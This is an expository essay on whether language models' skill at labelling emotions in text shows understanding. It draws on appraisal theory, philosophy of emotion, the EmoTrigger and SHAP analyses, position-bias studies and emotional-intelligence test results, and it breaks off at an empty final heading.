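# Does Recognising Emotions Show That a Language Model Understands What It Reads?

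## Emotion labels, the events behind them, and claims of understanding

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to follow instructions. These models are good at naming the emotion in a piece of writing. Given a message about a missed flight, a model will probably answer "annoyance", as most readers would. Some people take such an answer as a sign that the model has understood the situation in the message, and some go further and conclude that it understands what it reads in general. Others think it shows neither.

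### How a model labels an emotion

To get a label, a researcher gives the model an instruction (a prompt) that contains the text and a list of emotion words, and the model replies with one of the words. A typical list comes from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of about 58,000 English comments from the discussion site Reddit. The list has 27 emotions, plus "neutral". At least three raters read each comment and marked the emotions they thought its writer was expressing. They saw only the comment, not its author or the forum it came from.

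Nobody asked the writers of the GoEmotions comments what they had felt, so a "correct" label is one that other readers agree on. Two or more raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but three or more did so on only 31%. Missing context partly explains the disagreement. Yang and colleagues (2023, cited in *Emo Pillars*, 2025) found that more of the labels fit a comment when the context is absent.

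In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four models 2,000 of these comments. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, they collected 40 answers per comment from each model. They then compared the share of answers for each emotion with the share of human raters who had chosen it. The correlation between the two was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, depending on the model, and 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. Grateful people tend to write "thanks", and approval has no marker nearly as strong. Words like "thanks" and "devastated" are surface cues, which are features of the wording or topic that tend to accompany an emotion but don't cause it.

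### Appraisal, and the cancelled exam

Suppose two students read the same email from their university, sent the night before an exam to say it is cancelled. One has not studied and feels relieved, while the other has prepared for months and feels frustrated.

Psychologists explain the difference by appraisal, a person's evaluation of an event in light of their own goals and beliefs. Magda Arnold began the scientific study of appraisal in 1960, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a family of theories has developed since. These theories share the claim, stated in *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013), that the relation between events and emotions varies while the relation between appraisals and emotions is stable. How a student appraises the cancellation of the exam is therefore a much better guide to what the student will feel than the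 fact that the university cancelled it.

Appraisal theorists differ over the full list of things people evaluate, but most accept five dimensions. Here they are for the two students.

| Dimension | Question about the event | Student who had not studied | Student who had prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does it matter to my goals? | Yes, she expected to fail | Yes, he had planned months around it |
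| Congruence with goals | Does it help or hinder them? | It helps: she has escaped, at least for now | It hinders: his work cannot pay off tomorrow |
| Certainty | Do I know what is happening and what comes next? | Not fully, but any delay suits her | No, and without a new date he cannot plan |
| Control | Can I do anything about it? | She can use the extra time | He cannot make the exam go ahead |
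| Accountability | Who or what brought it about? | She hardly cares | The answer may change what he feels |

The last row, which Moors and colleagues call agency, matters most for telling one unpleasant emotion from another. In *From Appraisal to Emotion*, Ellsworth and Smith (1988) asked 240 students to recall unpleasant episodes of a specified kind, such as one that someone else was responsible for or one that nobody could control, and to report what they had felt. Levels of anger, guilt and sadness varied with responsibility and control as the theory predicts, with anger linked to blaming another person, guilt to blaming oneself, and sadness to circumstances beyond anyone's control. The prepared student's frustration may well turn into anger if a careless administrator lost the exam papers, whereas he is more likely to be sad if a flood closed the hall. The study did not find the differences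 in emotion that the theory predicts for certainty.

Real feelings are also more mixed than the example suggests. In an earlier study, Smith and Ellsworth questioned students before a midterm exam and again when they received their grades. Most reported feeling two or more emotions at once, particularly before the exam. The prepared student might feel some relief too.

*The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) describes a survey in which more than 3,000 working adults imagined overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them at a party. Respondents could choose several emotions from a list, and 42.8% chose anger, 38.3% sadness, 23.8% contempt, and 14.2% good humour. Appraisal theory tries to explain this kind of variation in response to a single event. A meta-analysis of 309 studies, *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), found that 75% of the links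 theorists had predicted between particular appraisals and emotions were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33. A single appraisal therefore makes some emotions more likely but does not determine which one a person feels.

Critics have long objected that much of this evidence consists of people's own reports, which may show only what people believe makes an emotion appropriate, not what causes it. This is a serious objection to a theory of how emotions arise. It is a weaker objection to appraisal as an account of reading, because a reader working out what the two students feel has little to rely on except such beliefs about when relief or frustration makes sense.

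### What the label captures and what it omits

"Relief" and "frustration" do separate the two students, and the words carry more information than "good" and "bad" would. In the GoEmotions definitions, relief follows "release from anxiety or distress", pride is due to one's own achievements, and grief comes especially from a death. Anyone who applies these labels correctly has already said something about the type of event that came before. Other definitions describe only the feeling: anger is "a strong feeling of displeasure or antagonism", whatever brought it on. (GoEmotions has no label for frustration at all. A rater would have to settle for annoyance, disappointment or anger.)

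An emotion label doesn't describe the events behind the emotion. A reader given only "relief" cannot recover the exam, the unopened textbook or the fact that a postponement would have brought the same relief. Nor can a reader given only "frustration" recover the months of work or whom, if anyone, the student blames. A labelling task tests only the naming of a feeling, which Scherer and Moors describe as a secondary and optional step in the emotion process, after the appraisal and the bodily changes.

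Texts differ in how much a reader must infer to recognise an emotion. Bonard and Cortal (2024), in *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis*, borrow a distinction from the linguist Raphaël Micheli. A writer can name the emotion ("I'm so relieved"), display it ("Cancelled! Ha!"), or suggest it by describing a situation ("They've cancelled the exam and I hadn't opened the book"). In the last case there is no emotion word, so the reader has to infer the feeling from the event. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, give two examples: "the tyrant passed away" and "my dog passed away". Both report a death with the same verb, but the first suggests relief and the second sadness. A reader can infer this difference only by considering what each death would mean to the writer.

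Researchers who build emotion software have mostly treated labelling an emotion and identifying the event behind it as separate tasks. Klinger (2023), in *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis*, distinguishes emotion classification, which assigns an emotion to a stretch of text, from emotion role labelling, which also identifies who feels the emotion and which words describe its cause. Classification is more popular, but a system can score well on it without being able to identify why someone feels the emotion.

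### Four claims and a fifth

Someone who says that a model "understands emotions" may mean any of several things.

The most modest claim is that the model names the emotion. Given the prepared student's message, it returns "frustration" or the nearest word on the list.

A stronger claim is that the model knows the cause of the emotion. Asked why the student is frustrated, it picks the cancellation over the other things he mentions, such as the late hour or the bad coffee. This can be easier than it sounds, because a short message may contain only one event to pick.

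Understanding the student's frustration takes more than naming it. A person who understands it can also say how the student would have felt if the university had moved the exam by an hour, or if he too hadn't studied. Emotion understanding means knowing what someone feels, why they feel it, and how the feeling would differ if the situation did.

The broadest claim is that the model understands texts in general, including leases and chemistry textbooks, and does not merely process their wording. Emotion understanding might be evidence for this, but neither ability obviously guarantees the other, since many people understand chemistry textbooks well but often misjudge how others feel.

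These claims need different evidence, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the next. Whether a model feels anything is a fifth question, separate from whether it recognises feelings correctly. A doctor can recognise panic in a patient's letter without panicking, and an infant can be distressed without being able to name or explain it.

### Two senses of "grounding"

Critics often say that a model's emotion judgements lack grounding, and they use the word for two quite different things.

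An emotion judgement is grounded in the event when it depends on the triggering event that the text describes. If the event changes but the tone and vocabulary stay the same, a grounded judgement changes where it should. A model's answer of "frustration" is grounded if the model gives it because the message mentions the cancelled exam and the months of work, but not if it would give the same answer to any message containing "ugh".

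Words are grounded in the world when they are connected to the things, experiences or actions they are about. The students can connect the word "exam" to their experience of taking exams, while a model trained on text alone has learned the word only from its use alongside other words.

Either kind can occur without the other. A tired teacher who skims the message, sees "ugh" and thinks "annoyed" has plenty of experience of exams but hasn't based the judgement on the event. A program that has encountered only text might still track every change in the story and adjust its answer correctly each time. An experiment that varies the event can settle whether a judgement is grounded in the event, but it cannot by itself answer the objection that the program has no experience of exams. Two people can misunderstand each other for a long time if one is thinking of the experiment and the other of the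 objection.

### Validity, and three views

Deciding between the four claims depends partly on validity, the degree to which a test result supports the claim drawn from it. A spelling test can be fair and still be a poor basis for saying that a child writes well. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. They separate the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the answers. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks and found that almost all had a weakness in at least one area. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

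The GoEmotions task is to choose emotion labels for a short comment, and the usual metric is agreement with the raters. This closely matches the ability to recognise the emotion that readers find in a comment. Even a high score is much weaker evidence of emotion understanding, because the task covers what the writer feels but not why, or how the feeling would change with the situation. The score is weaker still as evidence of a grasp of meaning in general, unless someone can show that people or programs cannot do well on the task without it.

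People disagree about whether anyone can show that a language model understands what it reads. Some hold that an emotion label means little unless it is based on the event that caused the emotion. Others hold that correct judgements about emotion are evidence of understanding. The most sceptical hold that no performance on text alone, however good, could show that a model grasps meaning.

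## The argument that an emotion label is hollow without its cause

Singh, Caragea and Li (2024) argue in *Language Models (Mostly) Do Not Consider Emotion Triggers When Predicting Emotion* that an emotion label means little without the event that caused the emotion. Researchers know little about whether a program that detects an emotion uses the emotion's cause. Singh and colleagues write that until someone investigates this, the claim that a model can interpret emotions "is hollow". They cite William James's *What is an Emotion?* (1884) in support.

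The argument takes up a single sentence of their paper. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. People interpret an emotion by connecting it with the event that triggered it.
2. A model interprets emotions in this sense only if its labels depend on triggering events.
3. A model can give correct labels that do not depend on triggering events, for example by reacting to the word "devastated".
4. Correct labels therefore do not show that a model interprets emotions. Anyone who claims that it does must first find out how its labels relate to the triggers.

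A correct label can clearly come from a surface cue. The claim about people is less certain, because people take shortcuts too, as the tired teacher did with "ugh". But the teacher could work out what was wrong by reading the message again.

"Hollow" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody has produced the evidence for a claim, which may still be true, or that an interpretation is missing something. The numbered conclusion concerns only missing evidence, but the citation of James suggests the more serious complaint that a label without its cause is a sort of imitation.

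### What James meant by "hollow"

James argues that the sight of a bear sets off changes in the body, and that our feeling of those changes is the fear, so we are "afraid because we tremble". This reverses part of the common-sense order, in which we meet a bear, feel frightened and run.

James uses the word "hollow" in a passage about faking emotions. He writes that an emotion changes so many parts of the body that nobody can reproduce all the changes at will. A person can move the right muscles but cannot control the skin, glands or heart in the same way. An attempt to imitate an emotion without its "normal instigating cause" therefore tends to be hollow, much as a pretended sneeze lacks something that a real one has. Someone pretending to be afraid of a bear lacks the bodily disturbance that a real bear would have produced.

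James's point is about producing an emotion in oneself. A reader who labels a stranger's message is not trying to feel the stranger's emotion, and James does not discuss what it takes to recognise one.

Other passages in the article fit the argument badly. James thinks that without the bodily changes, we might still see the bear "and judge it best to run", or receive an insult and think it right to hit back, but we could not feel afraid or angry. Grief without tears and sobs would be "a feelingless cognition that certain circumstances are deplorable". That is close to what a reader needs to say that somebody else is grieving, and over what.

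James even suspects that strong feeling and good judgement are often found in different people. He contrasts expert critics, who judge paintings and music well while feeling very little, with an English couple who sat in front of Titian's *Assumption* in Venice. They stayed for more than an hour on a bitterly cold day, full of a sentiment that James thought would have sickened the painter.

James also does not hold that a real emotion needs a fitting event. His article mentions asylum patients with "absolutely unmotived fear", and a friend whose attacks of dread seemed to end as soon as he could breathe deeply and hold himself upright.

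James's theory therefore doesn't support treating an emotion label as fake when it is given without a cause. If he is right, a model without a body cannot have the emotions he describes, but it might still interpret other people's. The demand for evidence still stands, because it never depended on James. The claim that people interpret emotions through events stands too. Singh and colleagues also cite appraisal theory for that claim, and it is a much better source.

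### What an emotion is about

The argument has a firmer basis in philosophy. Emotions are usually about something, and in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963) the philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished an emotion's particular object from its formal object. The particular object is whatever the emotion is about, such as this bear or that letter. The formal object is the property that the person implicitly ascribes to that thing by having the emotion. The formal object of fear is danger. People fear bears, exams and poverty, and in each case they take the thing to be dangerous to them in some way. On one widely used list, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anger represents slights, sadness losses, and shame failures to live up to one's ideal of oneself.

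James gives a good illustration. Ill treatment may mean a blow aimed at the skull in one society and "cutting me in the street" in another. He writes that the action hardly matters as long as one perceives the hostile intent in it.

An emotion label therefore has more content than it appears to. If we call the prepared student angry about the cancelled exam, we are saying that he feels slighted by something about it, perhaps an administrator's carelessness or the lateness of the email. A reader who calls him angry but has no idea what the slight might be cannot tell whether his anger is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people can defend their anger by pointing to another person's contemptuous tone, but that it would be hard to justify the taste of chocolate in the same way.

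An emotion is not always about what caused it, which complicates an argument stated in terms of triggers. Kenny proposed a test for telling an emotion's object (what it is about) from its cause. For a sentence such as "she is angry because the train was late", the test is whether it could be true if she did not know or believe that the train was late. If it could not, the lateness is the object of her anger; otherwise it is only a cause.

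Ellis (1970), in *Causes and Objects of Emotions*, accepts that Kenny's test for distinguishing an emotion's object from its cause works in some cases. A man may be melancholic because of liver trouble he knows nothing about, and nobody would say he is melancholic about his liver. But Ellis also describes a wartime leader who learns that his generals have lost another position through incompetence. Hours later he sees his secretary standing about and flies into a rage. He is enraged with the secretary, and the generals' incompetence is the cause of his short temper. Yet their incompetence could have had that effect only because he believed in it, so Kenny's test wrongly counts it as the object. Ellis concludes that we can draw the distinction only in some cases.

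Someone who understood the leader's rage would know about both the generals and the secretary, but someone asked to underline "the trigger" in an account of the episode might reasonably choose either. Some moods, such as depression caused by iron deficiency, may not be about anything, and their cause may not appear in what the person writes.

Formal objects are controversial, and *Emotions and formal objects* (2007) gives reasons to doubt that they distinguish one emotion from another. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that most emotions are about something, and that a reader who cannot say what an emotion is about has missed a large part of it.

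### Knowing the cause and understanding why

Suppose the prepared student's flatmate asks what is wrong with him, and the student's sister replies that he is frustrated because the university cancelled the exam. The flatmate now knows why the student is frustrated, but it would be odd to say the flatmate understands why if the flatmate has no idea whether a one-hour delay would have frustrated him just as much.

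The philosopher Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is so consists largely of abilities. A person who understands can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, including in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different. The flatmate can repeat the sister's explanation but cannot adapt it. By this standard, someone who correctly names a feeling and its cause but cannot say what would have changed the feeling does not understand it.

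Other philosophers dispute parts of this account. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same abilities, so understanding is not a special kind of know-how. Morita examines this argument and a related one, and defends the view that understanding why is more than knowing the cause. This dispute matters little for judging a reader or a model, because Sullivan also accepts that understanding involves abilities to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions, so an assessor still has to test for them.

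*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* raises a different objection, that Hills's account of moral understanding is too narrow, partly because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If the same is true of emotions, a reader might pass every test of explanation and still lack something, because the abilities tested would be necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

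Kenny and Hills together give a better argument than the one that relies on James. An emotion label implies that a person sees something in their situation in a particular way. To understand the emotion, a reader must be able to say what the person's view is and how the feeling would differ if that view were different. A reader can label the emotion correctly without being able to do either, so a correct label is not enough to show that they understand it.

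This version is more lenient than the original in one respect, because it treats labels that do not come from the trigger as a reason to look further, not as proof that understanding is absent. The teacher who labels a message from the word "ugh" may understand annoyance perfectly well but not have used that understanding this time. The new version is stricter in another respect, because naming the trigger is no longer enough. It does not imply that language models fail, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

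### The EmoTrigger experiment

Singh and colleagues ran one of the first, on models from 2023. They assembled EmoTrigger, a collection of 900 short English texts that already had emotion labels. It contains 160 tweets about hurricanes, 160 sentences from an online network of cancer survivors, and 580 comments from GoEmotions. Three linguistics undergraduates read each text with its label and marked the words that identify what triggered the emotion. In "We were really blessed with very good doctors", labelled joy, the trigger is "very good doctors".

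The students agreed closely, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So people can find triggers reliably in short texts, at least when they know which emotion to explain.

The researchers tested the language models GPT-4 from OpenAI, Llama 2 from Meta, and Alpaca, an open model. They asked each model to name the emotions in a text, then the words that were most important for detecting them. In a separate test, they told the models the emotion and asked what triggered it. They also trained EmoBERTa, a smaller program that only assigns labels, and used a statistical method to estimate which words its labels depended on.

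The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that the model finds. Each range covers the scores for the three sources of text.

| Model | Naming the emotion | Overlap between important words and triggers | Finding the trigger when told the emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.68–0.71 |
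| Llama 2 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.25–0.28 | 0.28–0.31 |
| Alpaca | 0.71–0.76 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.19–0.23 |
| EmoBERTa | 0.34–0.48 | 0.18–0.21 | Not tested |

Llama 2 provides the strongest support for the argument. It usually named the right emotion, but the words it listed as important overlapped little with those the students had marked. The two columns measure different tasks, though, and picking the right words out of a sentence is harder than picking a label from a list. On a more lenient measure that counts partial triggers, GPT-4's score rises to between 0.87 and 0.89. Llama 2's reaches only 0.27 to 0.31, so disagreement about where a phrase begins and ends does not explain its low score.

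The last column shows that Llama 2 did hardly any better even when the researchers told it the emotion and asked outright for the trigger. It seems to have been poor at picking out triggers whatever the instructions. Its list of important words may therefore reflect that weakness and be little guide to how it arrived at the label.

To find out what the important words were, if not triggers, Singh and colleagues compared them with two other sets of words. The first was from EmoLex, a dictionary of words that people associate with emotions. The second was keyphrases, the phrases that best indicate a text's topic, which the TopicRank algorithm finds by grouping related phrases and ranking the groups. All four models' important words correlated more strongly with the keyphrases than with the emotion words. For Llama 2, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.72 with keyphrases and 0.31 to 0.37 with emotion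 words. For EmoBERTa, they were 0.82 to 0.96 with keyphrases and 0.38 to 0.71 with emotion words.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were better at picking up topical cues than at understanding emotions as people do. In a forum for cancer patients, for example, a program could do fairly well without relying on emotion words, by associating "cancer" with fear whatever the writer said about the disease.

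But a text's topic can also be what the emotion is about. In one of the paper's examples, the writer's relative or friend has a spot on the liver that doctors think is cancer. GPT-4 labelled the text "fear" and gave "cancer" as the only important word. The possible cancer is surely what the writer is afraid of, but that one word cannot show whether GPT-4 connected the fear with the doctors' suspicion or merely with the topic.

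The figures for GPT-4 are also hard to reconcile. On the hurricane tweets, its important words correlated at 0.95 with the keyphrases, so the two sets should be nearly the same. Yet GPT-4's words scored 0.66 for overlap with the triggers, while the keyphrases scored only 0.19. This may be partly because Singh and colleagues averaged the correlations over emotion categories, but the discrepancy is still a reason not to rely heavily on the keyphrase result.

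### Are the listed words the ones that mattered?

The weakest part of the method is that the three language models listed their own important words. The prompt's format puts the emotion before the words, and a language model writes its reply in order, so the list is at best an explanation of a label the model has already given. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the explanation is true. Psychologists who rely on people's own reports of their appraisals face the same difficulty.

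Some of Singh and colleagues' observations support this doubt. GPT-4 readily supplied triggers for emotions it had identified wrongly. Even when it identified the emotion correctly, it sometimes chose different triggers than when the researchers told it the emotion. The simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was composing a plausible answer each time, although a faithful report of what mattered could also differ between the two tasks.

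Low overlap with the triggers is also partly a result of how the request was worded. The model was asked for the words most important for detecting an emotion, and these are often not the words for its cause. In "I'm devastated, they've cancelled the exam", the cause is the cancelled exam, but the most useful word for detecting the emotion is "devastated", so a model that lists it has given a sensible answer.

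The models also saw worked examples, and these affect the result in ways that are hard to untangle. According to the main text of the paper, the examples presented the annotated triggers as the important words. If so, the researchers had in effect shown the models which kind of word to list, and some of the overlap would come from imitation. The prompt in the appendix is less consistent:

- For the sentence about the "very good doctors", the important words are "really blessed", which are not the trigger.
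- For a sentence about a "very scary and hard subject to discuss", they are "scary", "tears" and "hard", which match the triggers in part.
- For "Your adult children are a burden on you", they are "adult children" and "burden", exactly the trigger.

A model that imitated these examples might match the triggers more or less closely, depending on the text. Without the examples, GPT-4's overlap with the triggers fell from between 0.65 and 0.68 to about 0.50, and Alpaca's fell by roughly half. The prompt also told the models not to answer "none", although the student annotators could record that a text had no trigger.

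### What SHAP measures

EmoBERTa cannot produce explanations for its answers, so Singh and colleagues used SHAP, a method that scores each word by its effect on the program's output. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It measures how much the output changes when each word of a text is revealed. The change depends on which words are already visible, so SHAP averages it over every possible order of revealing them. A positive score means that the word pushed the program towards its answer.

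Because SHAP works from the program's responses to altered texts, it avoids relying on the program's own explanation, which could be made up. But SHAP reports averages, which can hide what matters to the argument about triggers. Two imaginary programs and the two-word message "exam cancelled" illustrate this. The table shows how strongly each program answers "frustration", on a scale from 0 to 1.

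| Visible words | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "exam" only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "cancelled" only | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "exam cancelled" | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Program A reacts strongly only when both words appear, as we would expect if it were responding to the cancellation of an exam. Program B adds a fixed amount for each word, and would do so even if the words came from unrelated sentences.

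In Program A, "exam" adds nothing if it appears first and 0.6 if it appears second, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.3. In Program B it adds 0.3 either way. "Cancelled" averages 0.4 in both. The two programs therefore get identical scores, although only Program A responds to anything like an event. An event usually depends on how words combine, and a separate score for each word cannot show whether the program has combined them.

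SHAP has other known limits. A text with missing words may be unlike anything in the program's training data, so the program's output may be a poor guide to how it processes normal sentences. The result can also depend on what SHAP puts in place of a hidden word. A 20-word text has more than a million possible combinations of visible and hidden words, so SHAP usually relies on estimates.

Words that have the same effect also split the score between them. If either "devastated" or "heartbroken" alone would raise a program's output from 0 to 0.9, each scores 0.45, and neither looks very important. This matters because Singh and colleagues counted a word for EmoBERTa only if its score passed a cut-off, 0.85 for an exact match with a trigger and 0.60 for a partial one. They chose these cut-offs, which affect the measured overlap, using a separate sample of 200 texts.

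None of this shows that EmoBERTa or Llama 2 used the triggers. EmoTrigger is reasonable evidence that several 2023 models were much better at naming emotions than at picking out causes. It is much weaker evidence about what the models' emotion labels depended on, which is the subject of the paper's title. A direct test would change the event and check whether the label changes with it.

### Finding the cause without reading the text

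Even a model that names the right cause every time may be using a shortcut. Researchers had found this problem before anyone tried the task on chatbots.

Ding and Kejriwal (2020), in *An Experimental Study of The Effects of Position Bias*, examined what was then the standard test of cause extraction, a set of 2,105 passages from Chinese city news. Each passage has several clauses, one of which contains an emotion word, and the task is to find the clause that gives the emotion's cause. In one passage, a man drives a woman to buy what she needs for college, "which really made her touched". The cause is in the clause immediately before the emotion word, as are 54% of the causes in the set. Another 24% are in the same clause as the emotion word.

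Ding and Kejriwal wrote a program that picks a clause as the cause at random, without using the text, weighting each position by how often causes occur there. Its F1 score was 0.54, compared with 0.56 for the best of the older methods, which combined grammatical rules, common-sense knowledge and machine learning.

Three newer neural networks had scored higher, at 0.68, 0.72 and 0.76, and their developers credited a better grasp of the content. All three also used position as an input. Ding and Kejriwal built a smaller set of 779 passages in which the common positions occurred about equally often. On this set, the networks' scores fell to 0.39, 0.41 and 0.54.

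Despite the large fall, the networks seem to have used the text to some extent, though far less than their original scores suggested. Guessing by position scored just 0.24 on the balanced set, and every network still beat that comfortably. The fall may also be partly due to the smaller set giving them less to learn from. *Span-level Emotion-Cause-Category Triplet Extraction with Instruction Tuning LLMs and Data Augmentation* (2025) notes in its review of the field that research published in 2021 also found many cause-extraction models relying on position.

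The regularity comes from how journalists write. Ding and Kejriwal found cue words such as "because", "made" and "after hearing" in about half of the cases where the cause came one clause earlier, and in 87% of those where it shared a clause with the emotion. Human readers rightly use such signals too, but a program that relies only on them would find the clause about the cancelled exam without using the fact that people prepare for exams. It would have no basis for answering a question about what would have happened if the student had not studied.

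### Later tests of triggers

GPT-4 was already an exception in the EmoTrigger experiment, hence the "mostly" in the paper's title. Researchers have since given newer models similar tasks.

*Why We Feel What We Feel* (Attri, Attri and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on finding the emotions in customer reviews and copying out the words that gave the cause of each. Three trained raters marked all 2,400 reviews, which came from Amazon, Yelp and TripAdvisor. The raters agreed slightly less about causes (kappa 0.84) than about emotions (0.88), so identifying causes is a little less clear-cut even for people. The models did better with a prompt that led them through the task in steps and made them check their answers.

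Attri and colleagues also trained a very small model, with about a billion adjustable parameters, specifically for this task. It outperformed general models up to seven times its size. This is useful for a company that wants to sort its reviews, but it makes the score a weaker sign of understanding. If modest training can teach a small model to copy out the phrases that raters would mark, doing so is little evidence that a model could explain how a customer would have felt had the shoes arrived a week late.

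Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generation or Judgement?*, tested a model on conversations, where one speaker's emotion may be caused by something another said earlier. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to find the causes of emotions, and varied the question. Asked to list every emotion and all its causes in a complete conversation, the model found between 24% and 55% of the true pairs, depending on the collection. It recognised 93% to 98% of the true pairs when the researchers showed it just two remarks and asked whether the first had caused the emotion in the second.

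Feng and colleagues take this apparently large recovery to show that the model can recognise causes but struggles to find and list them all. Part of the explanation may be that the model tends to answer "yes", since a model that always does so recognises every true cause. In another of their tests, the model judged whether each remark in the conversation was a cause, and only 33% to 52% of the remarks it accepted were actual causes.

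Precision rose to between 58% and 68% when the researchers let the model consider only the emotional remark and the four before it. Between 87% and 94% of the true causes lie within that range. Some of the precision again came from the position of the remarks, this time because the researchers had limited which ones the model could consider.

These results come from a small model, and Attri and colleagues' study predates the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4 named at least part of the trigger in most of the EmoTrigger texts, so it would be surprising if its much more capable successors did worse. Llama 2's performance is not a good enough reason to call those successors' emotion labels hollow.

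## The case that judging emotions correctly is evidence of understanding

Amy is applying to two colleges. She wants to go to the local state college, but her parents favour a private one. The private college accepts her and the state college turns her down. The story names no emotion, yet most readers would expect Amy to be disappointed. If she had wanted the private college, they would expect the same two decisions to make her happy.

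A reader needs to know both Amy's results and her preference to tell how she feels. Suppose a researcher writes a set of such stories in which each preference appears equally often with each result. No single sentence would then go with happiness more often than with disappointment, so a program that only adds up surface cues, like Program B in the "exam cancelled" example, could do no better than guess.

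Cases like Amy's support a positive argument for understanding:

1. When a text names no emotion, the right answer depends on what happened, whom it happened to and what that person wanted.
2. Some models repeatedly give the right answer for new and varied texts of this kind.
3. Luck, memorised answers and surface cues would not produce such a record.
4. The best explanation is that these models have some grasp of the situations they read about.

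People judge each other's understanding this way all the time. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil has understood a story asks a few questions the pupil has not heard before, and does not need to examine the pupil's brain.

The variety of the texts matters as much as the number of right answers. A program could get every version of Amy's story right by checking whether the college she wanted is the one that follows the words "accepted at". This rule picks up something true about Amy's situation, but it is useless for a story about a man whose train is late. The more kinds of situation a model handles, the less plausible it is that it has a separate trick for each. Concluding that the model has "some grasp" is also modest, since it leaves open whether the model works things out as people do.

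### Cappelen and Dever on judging by behaviour

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a much bolder conclusion in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands us when we ask it for the capital of France. They then assume that mental capacities are connected, so that anything able to understand and answer questions also has beliefs and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026).

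Cappelen and Dever accept that a language model is a sophisticated form of autocomplete, but they reject the claim, often made by sceptics, that it is just that. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, and also a treasure. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and that if "everything" excludes understanding from the start, the argument assumes its conclusion.

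Cappelen and Dever are right that we cannot tell, just from knowing that a model predicts text, whether it has to grasp Amy's situation to predict well. But their positive argument depends on their opening observation, and a sceptic will say that all anyone observes is ChatGPT answering as if it understood. Cappelen and Dever spend a chapter defending their starting point. Someone who cares only about emotion judgements can avoid that dispute, because in the argument from Amy's story, understanding is a hypothesis to test against rival explanations.

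Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating poor performance as proof that a model has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. This is a good defence of the claim that models have minds of some kind, but a much weaker defence of the claim that they have any particular ability. A child who regularly gets long division wrong has a mind but cannot yet do long division. If a model's successes in judging emotions count as evidence that it understands, its failures must count as evidence that it doesn't.

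### Five tests of emotional intelligence

Psychologists have developed tests of how well people reason about emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. On average, the models got 81% of the answers right, compared with 56% for people.

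The most relevant of the five is the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU). In one of its 42 items, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In six items, they work backwards from an emotion to its likely cause. One of these describes Quan, who felt surprised while talking with his wife about their day, and lists five things that might have happened.

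Psychologists based the STEU's correct answers on appraisal theory, which links relief to the end of something unwelcome, so relief is the answer for Alfonso. The other tests differ in what they require and in how their correct answers were chosen.

| Test | Items | What the test-taker does | Basis for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | 42 | Chooses a likely emotion, or its likely cause | Appraisal theory |
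| GEMOK-Blends | 20 | Chooses the pair of emotions that fits a longer story | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion |
| STEM | 44 | Chooses the most effective action for someone in a difficult situation | Experts' judgement |
| GECo Regulation | 28 | Chooses the two thoughts closest to their own in an upsetting situation | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping |
| GECo Management | 20 | Chooses how to respond to another person's emotion | Theory of conflict management |

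Only the STEU and GEMOK-Blends test whether someone can work out what another person feels. The other three tests are mainly about what to do, and a model could do well on them by knowing the sort of advice sensible people give. The GEMOK-Blends stories also describe physical reactions and thoughts, as well as events. In one, Rachel's heartbeat quickens at a concert by her favourite band and she wishes the moment could last for ever, so a reader can judge her feelings partly from these signs.

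The comparison with people also needs some care, because the 56% comes from the studies that first validated the tests, and most of those samples were students (200 Australian undergraduates for the STEU). Still, the models' lead is large, and it would be hard to get 81% of these questions right by reacting to emotion words alone. Alfonso's item, for example, has no emotion words outside the answer options.

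### ChatGPT's own test items

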